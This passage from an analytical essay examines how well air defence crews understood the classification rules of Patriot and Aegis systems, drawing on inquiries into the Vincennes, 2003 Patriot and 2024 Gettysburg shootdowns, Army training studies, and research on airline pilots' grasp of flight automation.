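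This would help to explain the reports of a descent, but Fogarty put more weight on stress. He thought that once the crew had heard "F-14", some of them unconsciously bent later information to fit, which he called "scenario fulfillment". The display made such errors easier. The large screens at which the captain and his senior officers looked did not show altitude beside the track. An operator had to read the number off a smaller display, and had to compare two readings taken some seconds apart to find out whether the aircraft was going up or down. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the findings and asked for a better display of altitude. (The political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributes shortcomings of this kind to the way the Navy procured the software.)

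Captain Will Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after learning that the aircraft might be a threat. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Wood's diagnosis of overconfidence in the system, and with the common view of the Vincennes as a case of people trusting a computer too much. On Fogarty's evidence, Rogers trusted what his crew told him, while the computer had the correct altitude throughout. The captain of the Sides watched the same aircraft and decided that it was no threat to his own ship.

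The accident is therefore weak evidence that crews didn't understand how Aegis classified targets, and better evidence that they couldn't explain what was on their screens in the time they had. Still, the procedures for merging two tracks and for reusing an old track number were also hand-written software rules. An engineer could have looked them up, but a sailor in the middle of a gun battle could not, and may not have known that there was anything to look up.

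### An IFF fault that the new watch didn't know about

The cruiser Gettysburg was the air defence commander for the strike group of the carrier Harry S. Truman. Early on 22 December 2024, local time, aircraft from the Truman were returning after striking the Houthis in Yemen and defending the group against the drones and missiles the Houthis launched in response. The cruiser fired at two of the returning F/A-18s within about a minute. The first crew ejected just before the missile struck, and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

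The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" (the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake) on the cruiser. None of these is a computer fault, but passages of the investigation quoted in the press give the equipment a larger role.

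The Gettysburg's screens showed the jets as "unknown" contacts, and the combat information centre team "believed them to be enemy anti-ship cruise missiles", according to a passage quoted in The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The team made the misidentification themselves, whereas the Patriot crew in 2003 had accepted a wrong label from their system.

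The IFF reply and the data from Link 16, a radio network on which aircraft report their own position and identity, should have changed "unknown" to "friendly", but both had been unreliable for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists the IFF faults that sailors described to investigators: old replies that stayed on the screen, replies in Mode 5 (a newer encrypted mode) that didn't appear, and replies that the software failed to match with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network that combines the radar measurements of several ships and aircraft. Link 16 had been down that evening from about six until just after nine, and the Gettysburg fired at 11.25, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

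The matching fault is the least obvious. A transponder's reply reaches the ship as a code from a certain direction and distance, and the software has to attach it to the right track. If it doesn't, the track remains "unknown" even though the aircraft has answered correctly. The Tornado's own equipment was probably at fault, but on the Gettysburg a jet with a working transponder could also appear not to have replied, and its pilot could do nothing about it.

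Many of the sailors knew that the ship had such problems. CAPSS, an Indian air power think tank, writes that IFF, Link 16 and the Cooperative Engagement Capability all had known issues when the Gettysburg deployed. But the watch changed while the jets were returning, and the incoming operators didn't know that IFF was malfunctioning at that moment, The Washington Times (2025) reported from the investigation. The investigation report described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. So the crew could have known that IFF often failed without the people on watch knowing that it was failing then. To judge a particular track, an operator needs to know whether IFF is working at that moment, and that information has to come from the previous watch or a warning on the screen, not from a course or manual.

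A calculation with invented numbers shows how much such knowledge matters. Suppose 400 jets and 100 missiles approach a ship over a long campaign. If a working IFF system fails to identify 2 per cent of the jets, 8 jets and all 100 missiles appear as "unknown", so about 93 per cent of the unknown tracks are missiles. If a faulty system fails to identify 60 per cent of the jets, 240 jets and all 100 missiles appear as "unknown", so only about 29 per cent of the unknown tracks are missiles. An operator who doesn't know about the fault will be far too sure that an unknown track is a missile.

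The calculation also depends on how many friendly jets the operator expects. Observers on the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. If that had been true, nearly every unknown track heading for the ships would have been hostile, even with a faulty IFF system. The crew's false beliefs about the equipment and the jets each made the same mistake more likely on its own.

The crew had good reasons for not knowing what was in the air. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the night's strikes, and the air defence plan had not reached every unit involved. Commanders had reassigned some strike jets to defend the group, which surprised the captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to voice concern. The cruiser had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the strike group, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day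 exercise to two days. PAX's argument that operators of older air defences know their surroundings well depends on the crew having had time to learn them, and this crew had been back in the Red Sea for three days.

Radar coverage was also poor. Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar until shortly before the launches, and the group's airborne radar plane had trouble with its own radar. A returning jet that is detected late has little track history linking it to the carrier, and may seem to appear suddenly, as a low-flying missile does. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, but it would fit the crew's reading of the tracks.

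The investigators nevertheless found Captain Hodges's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given all the information available to him, though they granted that earlier decisions, some of them not his, had constrained him. They wrote that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the accident. The group's lawyer, for example, saw blue tracks, the colour for friendly forces, where others had identified a missile. But the battle watch captain gave no order to stop firing until nearly five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

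The lawyer's observation suggests that the correct identity was on somebody's screen at about the time of the launches. If so, part of the failure was that people didn't pass on information, as on the Vincennes. But the equipment mattered too. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the accident, but then describes how the IFF system and two radars were impaired. The investigation, as quoted in The War Zone, lists the poor condition of IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made the decision wrong. On this view, Hodges was at fault partly because he could have understood those defects and allowed for them.

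Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* adds that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. This form of automation bias is hard to notice. The crew relied on a missing mark rather than a false one, assuming that the computer would have marked the jets as friendly if they were friendly.

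The Navy's engineers seem to have been slow to understand the problem too. A Navy surface officer told reporters that the software fault behind the IFF trouble affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had discovered this only in connection with the Gettysburg case. Another senior officer said the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. People had written this software by hand, in a family of systems that had been at sea for four decades, yet its faults still came as a surprise in combat. Once the engineers identified the faults, however, they could change the code, which is the advantage people usually claim for written rules.

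### How much the classification rules mattered

One way to separate ignorance of the rules from other kinds of ignorance is to ask whether each crew would have held its fire if it had known the exact criteria its computer used to label targets. The table gives the wrong belief in each case and the knowledge most likely to have prevented the launch.

| Aircraft lost | What the crew believed | Source of the error | What they needed to know |
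|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile was coming at them | Broad criteria and a silent transponder | Friendly jets can meet the criteria |
| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile was coming, and "ready" was only a preparation | A false track (Hawley) or a misclassified jet (Central Command), then automatic mode | In automatic mode, "ready" can start a launch |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An F-14 was descending towards the ship | A wrongly credited IFF code and mistaken spoken reports | The computer's own altitude and IFF data |
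| F/A-18, 2024 | Cruise missiles were coming | Unidentified jets, which the crew took for missiles | IFF was failing, and jets were still in the air |

The card might have saved the Tornado if the crew had studied it beforehand and thought about which friendly aircraft would qualify. It probably would not have helped the airliner or the jet in 2024, because no classification rule had identified either as an attacker. In the 2003 F/A-18 case, it could have helped only if Central Command's version is correct and the crew had connected the card with the automatic mode before bringing the launchers to ready.

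This is less support than the argument for continuity needs, since only the Tornado inquiry clearly describes a crew that was too ready to believe a label. But operator opacity also includes not knowing when an output is likely to be wrong, and the inquiries give more evidence of that, even though an engineer could have printed out the rules of every system involved. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no training on false alarms, and the Gettysburg's watch didn't know that its unknown tracks were mostly worthless as evidence of an enemy. According to Hawley, the battalion's officers in 2003 mistook interference for a missile.

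The distinction between rules and sensors is artificial. The lack of an IFF reply was one of Patriot's criteria, so a dead battery or a blown fuse in an aircraft could change the output of a rule on the ground. An operator must know both the rule and the state of its inputs to judge the label. Replacing the written rule with a learned classifier would therefore have left most of these problems in place. A learned model that used IFF replies would also have received none from the Tornado, and a crew with the launchers at ready in automatic mode would have been just as surprised.

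### What the inquiries leave out

Much of what investigators wrote about the criteria is secret, as are the criteria themselves. The Gettysburg report was the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released that day, according to Breaking Defense, and many of its conclusions are blacked out. A censor would remove a passage about how Aegis identifies tracks and what the crew had learned about it. A crew may therefore have been ignorant of the rules even if the public findings don't say so.

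Investigators wanted to know what caused the loss, whether anybody had broken the rules of engagement and what to repair, none of which required testing how well the crew understood the automation. When the British board described the Patriot crew as fully trained, it meant that they had completed their courses. Nobody showed them recorded tracks and asked which ones the computer would label as missiles. The crew's statements afterwards are a poor substitute for such a test, because by then they knew what they had hit, and some had reason to fear punishment.

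Because investigators also know the outcome, they can pick out the signs that mattered, such as the blue tracks, the missing aircraft on the list of landings and the "multiple data points" that should have revealed the returning jets. A crew on watch sees these signs among many others, some of which suggest an attack. If the Gettysburg had held its fire and a cruise missile had hit the Truman, another board could have listed signs of an attack from the same screens. Even if people had enough information, as the investigators found, they may have had no practical way to tell which part of it to believe.

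Inquiries start from failures, which is the largest gap in their evidence. By the time of the Gettysburg accident, the Houthis had tried to attack U.S. Navy forces more than 200 times in little over a year, according to a chart in the investigation, and a Navy officer counted more than 30 surface warships in the fighting. Operators on those ships may have recognised wrong labels many times and not acted on them, which leaves no wreckage and usually no report. If computers mislabelled 100 friendly aircraft and crews caught 98 of the errors, inquiries would examine the other two, and someone who read only those inquiries might think that crews never catch errors.

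The bias can also hide ignorance. A crew that accepts every label without thinking will have a clean record as long as the labels are right, so no board will ask what the crew understood. Luck can also hide ignorance when a label is wrong. In February 2024, a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American Reaper drone by mistake, and the missiles failed to reach it only because of a fault in the ship's radar, according to Business Insider. The Gettysburg targeted a third jet without shooting at it, and this is in the public record because the ship had just fired at two others.

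## Studies of how Patriot and Aegis crews are trained

Studies of training include ordinary crews, while accident inquiries cover only crews that made a serious error. The studies also show what the armed forces tried to teach about the automation before anything went wrong. The Army sent its own researchers to study Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns, so its studies are especially detailed.

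### The Patriot Vigilance project

In the spring of 2004, Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss in Texas, invited the Army Research Laboratory to examine how Patriot operators worked with their system. Patriot units had made 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq, destroying ballistic missiles in nine and friendly aircraft in two. Vane complained of a "lack of vigilance" among operators and an "absolute trust in automation". The study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project.

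*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how the team worked. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Over the summer and autumn of 2004, the researchers read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched crews train and operate. Vane wanted them to explain how the air defence branch had reached a point where the accidents were almost inevitable, rather than reconstruct the accidents again, so they looked for causes that went back years. He had also told them at the start what he thought was wrong with the operators, and their findings largely agreed with him. Outsiders can't easily check this agreement, because the board reports that the team quotes are classified.

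The team first points to the designers, who automated much of the work without establishing what remained for the operators, whether people could do it, or how to train them for it. Operators still had to catch the computer's classification errors. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley, later software did not fully remove the causes, and the test results were not incorporated into operator training, tactics or standing procedures. The Army assumed that crews would make up for the errors, but never tested whether they could.

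The crews had little reason to look for such errors. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had strengthened confidence in the system, and Hawley writes that the Army let its users go on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles. This is the project's most direct statement about what crews knew, and it describes a false belief. An operator who holds that belief has no reason to check the computer's label, while one who has simply never heard of the classification criteria may still be cautious.

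Hawley is less definite about how the belief survived. He writes that users were not told about the classification problems, or that if they were told, they did little about them. In the second case, the failure was inaction by somebody in the air defence branch rather than ignorance among the crews. He also doesn't say how many operators held the belief.

The Army board that investigated the accidents criticised the training for using "rote drills" in place of "high-level judgment". Drills suit moving and setting up a battery, because the steps are known and their order seldom changes. But units taught crews to fight air battles in much the same way. A crew could then pass its evaluations by repeating a routine well, and both the crew and its commander would take a pass as proof that the crew was ready to fight.

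There is a reasonable case for drill, since an operator may have very little time. Hawley puts the decision time in the Tornado case at less than ten seconds, whereas the British board thought the crew had about a minute. Neither would have been enough to work through a long checklist. But Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, argue that experts make quick decisions differently. Drawing on the psychologist Gary Klein, they describe an expert who notices a few cues, recognises a familiar pattern, recalls the matching action, and briefly imagines how it would turn out.

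An operator who has trained only on real anti-radiation missiles knows one pattern that fits a fast, descending track pointed at the radar, and the response that goes with it is to fire. An operator who has also practised on false alarms may decide within seconds too, but knows a second pattern that the track may fit, a friendly jet descending to a nearby airfield.

The last step, imagining the outcome, depends on the operator's mental model, or working picture, of how the system behaves. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that trainees who aren't given a model will form their own, which may be wrong. Experience alone may not correct it. If a computer mislabels one track in 200, an operator who watches 100 tracks has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no errors. In a simulator, the operator will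 see none unless somebody has written one into the exercise.

Hawley also reviewed about 20 years of human-factors assessments to find out why nobody had warned of the problems. The early assessments looked mainly at controls, displays and symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews. He points out that operators who are new to a function often "don't know what they don't know", so a questionnaire is a poor way to find gaps in their knowledge. Some of the later problems had begun to appear in test results, but evaluators tended to dismiss them as isolated training matters that could be fixed afterwards, and most were left unfixed.

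The Army developed a new software release, Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the 2003 shootdowns. Between autumn 2005 and summer 2006, it prepared a unit to test the release. The researchers observed that the unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives. During the test, engagements of friendly aircraft were again far too frequent, as were lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and other conditions that lead to such engagements. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 required more of its operators than the Army's training standard provided.

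It is hard to say how much of this was the crews' fault. Hawley warns that when the people in a test are badly trained, nobody can separate their failings from the system's. Lost and mismatched tracks are tracking and communication faults, and they could mislead even a crew that knew every classification criterion. The test shows that three years after the accidents, crews still could not be relied on to catch the system's errors, although the design assumed they could.

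Part of the reason was administrative. When a test exposes an equipment fault, the programme manager has to submit a plan for correcting it before the Army will release the equipment, and an evaluator follows its progress. No such rule applied to training. The evaluators could report training problems to the commands responsible for schools and units, but believed they had no authority to demand a plan for correcting them. According to Hawley, the request to release PDB-6 mostly did not address the training problems.

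### Months of preparation and what they covered

Hawley and colleagues compared how long people prepared for three similar jobs: the Patriot tactical control officer, who authorises fire from inside the van; the tactical control assistant, the soldier who sits beside him; and the en route air traffic controller, who directs aircraft between airports.

| Job | Courses | Time in the unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
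| U.S. Patriot control officer | about 4 months | as little as 4 months | about 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot control assistant | 19 weeks | as little as 4 months | about 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | 15 months | at least 16 months | at least 31 months |
| U.S. en route controller | 4 months | 2 to 3 years | 28 to 40 months |

An Israeli recruit has four months of initial training, then at least four months as a junior assistant who may observe in the van under supervision. Two months of advanced training follow. The best sergeants go on to seven months of officer courses, a year as a junior control officer outside the crews that answer real alerts, and two months of tactics. The Israeli figure thus includes some general officer training, and selection along the way removes weaker candidates. The American figures are estimates from conversations with experts.

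Even without the three-month basic officers' course, the Israeli officer spends about three times as long in courses as the American one, so differences in what is counted don't explain the gap. All of the Israeli instruction for the two control jobs concerns the air battle, while more than half of the American assistant's 19 weeks covered maintenance, leaving less than ten weeks for learning to fight. Israeli operators must also pass periodic practical examinations, and those who fail come off alert duty automatically.

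Hawley and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert at a complex job. They don't claim that the Israeli army or the air traffic authorities have found the right length of training. Total training time also doesn't measure what anyone learned about classification. A crew could train on air battles for 31 months without seeing a wrong label, even though a crew could learn the main causes of such errors in an afternoon.

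The list of tasks on which a unit examined its crews is a better guide to the content of training. Hawley and Mares reproduce one from the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery. It has 12 levels, called gunnery tables. Soldiers had 90 days from arrival to pass the first four as individuals, 180 days to reach Table VIII with a crew, and 270 days to reach Table XII. Table VIII was the entry standard for a Patriot crew, and people in the branch told the researchers it was really a "learners permit".

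Much of the list concerns driving, maintenance, reporting and setting up the equipment. For the air battle, soldiers had to learn the function of every switch and every page of data on the console, recognise the symbols, know the capabilities of their fire unit, and fight simulated raids of growing intensity. No task mentions the criteria the computer uses to classify a track, or its known errors. One item is "knowledge of PATRIOT system", under which an examiner could have asked about both. The list comes from one battalion, and the sample forms attached to it are dated 1994, so it may be older than the report it appears in.

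The list should have met a standard that Hawley and colleagues take from the researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who hold that people working with imperfect automation need to learn how reliable it is, what causes its errors, and which situations trigger them. For the "missile" label that led to the Tornado being shot down, a crew would have had to learn roughly how often the label is false, that the criteria were broad and included a missing IFF reply, and that a friendly aircraft descending near the battery might therefore be labeled a missile. A crew could learn all of this without knowing the exact thresholds.

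### What had changed by the mid-2010s

By 2007, Hawley could cite some reforms. The Army had tried out a fire coordination centre at the battalion's command post, similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision to fire. The air defence school was revising its courses to include more active thinking and closely supervised practice. But ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, he still warned that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

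Another Army team reached a compatible view of the training at about the same time. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a project that ran from 2014 to 2016 for the Army Research Institute. The team interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the air defence school and 30 more from units and their headquarters, and watched two battalions go through certification before they deployed overseas.

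The certification had become more demanding than a plain drill. Experienced evaluators ran three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes and followed by a discussion. They added unexpected but plausible events, sometimes on the spot. Yet situations that required a real decision, beyond putting tasks in order, came up only once or twice a day. When a crew did badly, the evaluators tended to run the same scenario or a similar one again, and the crew tended to repeat the procedure it had used before. Graves and colleagues write that the aim was to get it right, "not necessarily understanding why it was right".

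Officially, the control assistant at the console was a sergeant or staff sergeant, but the assistants the team saw were mostly more junior, and in one case a private routinely did the job. All the control officers they saw were lieutenants, the group with the shortest initial Patriot training. The branch's experts included its warrant officers and the graduates of a ten-week "master gunner" course in the system's capabilities and limits, but these people often taught, evaluated or worked in a headquarters. Unit trainers often received little extra preparation and relied on their own experience and whatever material they found in the battery. What a new operator learned about wrong labels could therefore depend a good deal on who taught them.

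The evidence so far supports the view that crews learned procedures without the reasons behind them, but a questionnaire in the same project gives some evidence against it. Twenty soldiers from a brigade at Fort Bragg, 16 enlisted and four warrant officers, said how often their training had required them to analyse information to counter the "erroneous classification of tracks". Six answered "always", eight "often", three "occasionally" and three "never". If the answers are accurate, most of these soldiers knew that Patriot could misclassify a track. The experts the team consulted also named a misclassified track among nine situations that force a crew to make a difficult decision.

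The soldiers were less sure that they could counter wrong classifications. On a scale from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others), the 18 who rated themselves averaged 3.7 for this skill, the second lowest of 11. After about two hours with the team's new computer-based trainer, the average was 4.3, but Graves and colleagues did not count this rise among the clear improvements. Individual ratings varied widely. A soldier can also practise responding to wrong classifications many times without learning what causes them, if the instructor always announces the error or the scenario makes it obvious.

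The trainer itself provides little evidence of how well soldiers knew Patriot's rules. Soldiers looked at still pictures of a radar screen with the relevant data already collected and explained what they would do and why. The trainer then compared their answers with those of a panel of experts. Average scores fell from 76 per cent in the easiest module to between 42 and 53 per cent in the three hardest. But the designers wanted to keep secret information out of the trainer, so they made it require only the most basic knowledge of the real system. A low score meant that a soldier's priorities differed from those of the experts, who didn't always agree among themselves. The scores didn't measure whether the soldier could predict the computer's next label.

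### Rules that an Aegis crew writes itself

The Navy had to rethink its own training after the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. Hawley and Mares summarise more than ten years of Navy research that followed. The researchers concluded that operators can't build an accurate picture of a battle without deep technical and tactical knowledge, whatever equipment they have. They also concluded that Aegis training must prepare operators for non-routine situations, and that ships must train whole teams as well as individuals. The Army received similar recommendations after 2003.

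Aegis crews also write doctrine statements, the if-then rules that set the system's automatic actions. The Patriot studies describe no equivalent task. Real doctrine statements are secret, but an invented example can show what writing one involves.

Suppose a ship will patrol a coast from which an enemy fires low-flying cruise missiles. The officers first agree that they fear a missile that appears late and leaves little time to react. They then choose conditions that the computer can check and an action for it to take. Under their first draft, the computer automatically fires at any track that is labelled "unknown" or "hostile", is within 40 kilometres, flies below 500 metres and is closing at 200 metres per second or more.

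Next they test the draft on simulated tracks, all within 40 kilometres. The system fires at the missiles and ignores a high-flying airliner, but it also fires at a friendly jet returning low with a broken transponder. The officers therefore split the rule so that the system still fires at a "hostile" track that meets the other conditions, but only sounds an alert for an "unknown" one.

| Simulated track | Label | Height (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | First draft | Second draft |
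|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile, identified | hostile | 15 | 290 | fires | fires |
| Missile, not yet identified | unknown | 15 | 290 | fires | alerts |
| Airliner | unknown | 10,000 | 240 | no action | no action |
| Friendly jet, no IFF reply | unknown | 300 | 220 | fires | alerts |
| Same jet, wrongly identified | hostile | 300 | 220 | fires | fires |

The change can delay the ship's response. A missile at 290 metres per second covers 40 kilometres in 138 seconds, and if the crew needs 30 seconds to respond to the alert, the missile comes almost 9 kilometres closer. The captain has to decide whether protecting friendly jets justifies that delay. If he approves the second draft, the crew loads it, activates it when the ship enters the dangerous area, and switches it off when conditions change, for instance when many friendly aircraft are due back at once.

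A crew that has done this work can state its rule, predict what the rule will do with a new track, and explain an alert by pointing to the conditions that caused it. It has also looked for harmless aircraft that might fit the rule, which nobody had prepared the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to do. The officers understand the rule better than they would from a manual, because they have seen the first draft fail and know why they changed it. People who join the ship later may know only what a manual would tell them, or only that a certain statement is active.

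The last row of the table shows the limit of the officers' knowledge. The second draft is safe for friendly jets only if the label "hostile" is reliable, and the officers took that label as given. They might have written their rule without knowing what makes the computer, or a sailor at another console, call a track hostile. If they also wrote the rule that assigns the label, they might still not have known how the system produced that rule's inputs, such as the IFF reply and the track's measured height and speed. The crew's own rules eventually depend on software that came with the ship. A crew could know its entire doctrine without knowing that this software sometimes failed to attach a jet's IFF reply to the right track, as happened on the Gettysburg.

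Writing engagement rules doesn't by itself teach a crew how the system classifies aircraft, but it may encourage them to ask. Officers who have watched a simulated jet trigger their rule have more practical reason to find out how often a friendly aircraft shows up as "unknown" than a crew that only receives finished labels. Whether Aegis crews do ask depends on how the Navy trains them.

In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre gives a favourable account of how Aegis crews use automation, based partly on a visit to the Navy's Aegis training centre at Dahlgren, Virginia. He describes captains who use doctrine to set how much the ship may do by itself, from firing only on a person's order to engaging qualifying tracks without one. He sees the automation as carrying out decisions that people have made in advance. By contrast, he thinks the Patriot community of 2003 had handed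 too much of its judgement to the machine. The visit is good evidence of how the Navy wants its crews to think about automation, but weaker evidence of what a tired watch team at sea understands.

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly contrasted the Army and Navy as an example of how organisations with comparable technology can encourage different degrees of automation bias. In their account, the Army's training and culture led crews to trust Patriot by default, while the Navy kept people more firmly in charge of Aegis.

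The comparison is useful because it shifts attention from the individual operator to the institution, but it can't isolate the effect of training. An Aegis ship has a room of people watching the air picture under a captain with long experience, whereas a Patriot van may have had a lieutenant and a very junior soldier. Hawley's complaint about Patriot's nearly all-or-nothing automatic mode suggests that the systems also differ in how much their crews can adjust the logic. Any of these differences might explain why one service seems to have managed its automation better. The Navy's record also looked worse after December of the same year, when the Gettysburg's crew also relied too much on its equipment.

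### How well the crews understood the classification rules

Writers on autonomous weapons often go further than the Army's researchers and state as fact that air defence crews rarely grasped the logic of their systems. Bode and Watts make the broadest version of this claim in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which examines accidents and catalogues the automated functions of 28 air defence systems from around the world. They argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how a system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation around them, and can question the system's output in the time available. They also argue that decades of automation have made all of this harder.

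Bode and Watts's catalogue of 28 systems can show that many of them track, classify and engage targets with little human help, but it doesn't show what the operators knew. For that, Bode and Watts rely on a few accidents and on earlier research, in which Hawley's work on Patriot is prominent. Their agreement with him is therefore not independent confirmation.

The Army's studies also didn't directly measure how well crews knew the rules. They drew on inquiry documents, interviews, observed training, soldiers' self-ratings, and exercises scored against experts' decisions. The claim that crews didn't know the rules is therefore an inference from what their courses left out and how readily they trusted the system.

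Each of these inferences has a weakness. Soldiers also learn outside their courses. An operator may hear from an older colleague that the system sometimes mistakes a descending jet for a missile, or may notice it on a long deployment, and no task list would record this. Trust is also an unreliable sign of ignorance. A soldier who knew that labels could be wrong might still have fired because the training demanded it, and someone may distrust a computer without any idea of how it works.

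The evidence is stronger on some of the five abilities than on others. Most Patriot crews around 2003 probably did not know when a label was likely to be wrong. Tests had revealed the problem, but training did not teach crews about it, and according to Hawley, users believed that the confusion couldn't happen. No one has measured whether they could state the criteria or predict a label from a track's speed and height. By the mid-2010s, most of the soldiers Graves and colleagues questioned had at least practised dealing with misclassification, so the older description may no longer apply. Aegis officers who write doctrine must know their own rules well, but neither Scharre's nor CSET's account shows how far their knowledge extends into the underlying software.

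If this is right, people who argue that operators' poor understanding of automation is an old problem have good evidence for one important form of it, at least in one service and one period, but no evidence that crews found the written rules as unreadable as a neural network would be. The Patriot studies describe an army that had information about its system's errors but failed to teach it to crews. Hawley and colleagues thought better instruction could help but doubted that even well-prepared operators would always know when to trust the automation.

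The Army already has most of what it would need to test how well its crews understand the criteria Patriot uses to classify tracks. An examiner could pause one of the simulated air battles used for certification, hide the label the system gave a track, and ask the crew to predict it. If such results exist, they are probably secret, because an enemy could learn a good deal from them about the criteria and the crews who rely on them.

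## Experiments on what operators know about conventional automation

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether Patriot or Aegis crews can predict what their computers will do, but researchers have run such a test on airline pilots. Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University studied Boeing 737-300 pilots and the aircraft's flight management system, a computer that can fly a planned route and control height and speed. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports a survey, observations of training and a simulator experiment, which also appeared as journal papers in 1992 and 1994. The system follows rules that engineers wrote, and a pilot has to predict their results much as an air defence operator has to predict a label, although the system doesn't classify targets.

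### Airline pilots and the rules of the flight computer

The pilot gives the computer a target, such as a new altitude, and selects a mode, which determines how the computer will reach it. The computer also changes modes by itself. In one mode, for instance, the pilot chooses a rate of climb and the computer holds it. If the climb is so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the computer switches to a mode that keeps the speed within that range. A few letters on a cockpit display show which mode is active. A pilot who misses them, or doesn't know the rule, sees the aircraft change its climb for no apparent reason.

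Sarter and Woods sent questionnaires to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. These pilots had flown an average of 7,714 hours, 944 of them on the 737-300. Two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Understanding seemed to improve with experience. About half of the pilots with fewer than 1,200 hours on the aircraft reported such gaps, while about two thirds of those with more hours said they had none. Only 15 per cent of the pilots replied, so those who had been surprised may be over-represented.

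The incidents the pilots described are more informative than their ratings. In one, air traffic control had told a crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew had not changed the altitude in the computer. The aircraft flew past the point where it should have started descending, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots found the cause. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its calculated path. The descent rule had worked as written, but the crew had forgotten that it depended on a number they had entered earlier. The Patriot rule that counted a missing IFF reply as a sign of a missile could mislead a crew in a similar way.

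For the experiment, 20 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had line experience with the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor in the other seat played the air traffic controller, and an observer recorded what the pilot did. The researchers included problems like those in the survey, and in quiet moments they asked the pilot what the automation would do next or how it would react to a failure. They wanted to test whether pilots could use their knowledge during a flight, because they had seen trainees explain how the automatic throttle behaved in a normal takeoff but fail to apply this to an aborted one.

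Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The group did much worse on the behaviour of particular modes.

| What the pilot had to know | How the system works | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | The automatic throttle restores power unless the pilot disconnects it | 4 included the disconnection unprompted |
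| Which two mode indications appear during the takeoff run | One shows that the automatic throttle is in charge, the other that the pilot can override it | 5 expected both, 3 expected neither |
| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | Below 2,000 feet, with the automatic throttle armed | 5 knew the height |
| How to leave the approach mode after it has captured the runway's radio beams | Any of three actions will do it | 3 knew all three, 7 knew none |
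| How the computer holds its target speed in one type of automatic descent | The method depends on the type of descent | 9 knew |

The automatic throttle follows a simple rule during takeoff. It drives the engines to takeoff power below 64 knots, and above that speed it leaves the throttle levers where they are, so the pilot can move them by hand. If a pilot pulls the levers back at 40 knots without disconnecting the automatic throttle, the levers will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out the disconnection when they described the procedure. Three of the sixteen realised the omission when the researchers asked about it directly. One of the four pilots who had remembered the step couldn't say what it was for.

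Near the end of the flight, the researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The display then removed the glideslope indication and the bars that tell the pilot how to steer. Some pilots looking straight at the display took several minutes to notice. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to announce a fault. The Gettysburg's crew faced a similar difficulty when friendly jets appeared without the mark that should have identified them. Only about half of the pilots in the study could say what losing the beam would do to the aircraft at that height, and 15 per cent knew what would happen below 1,500 feet.

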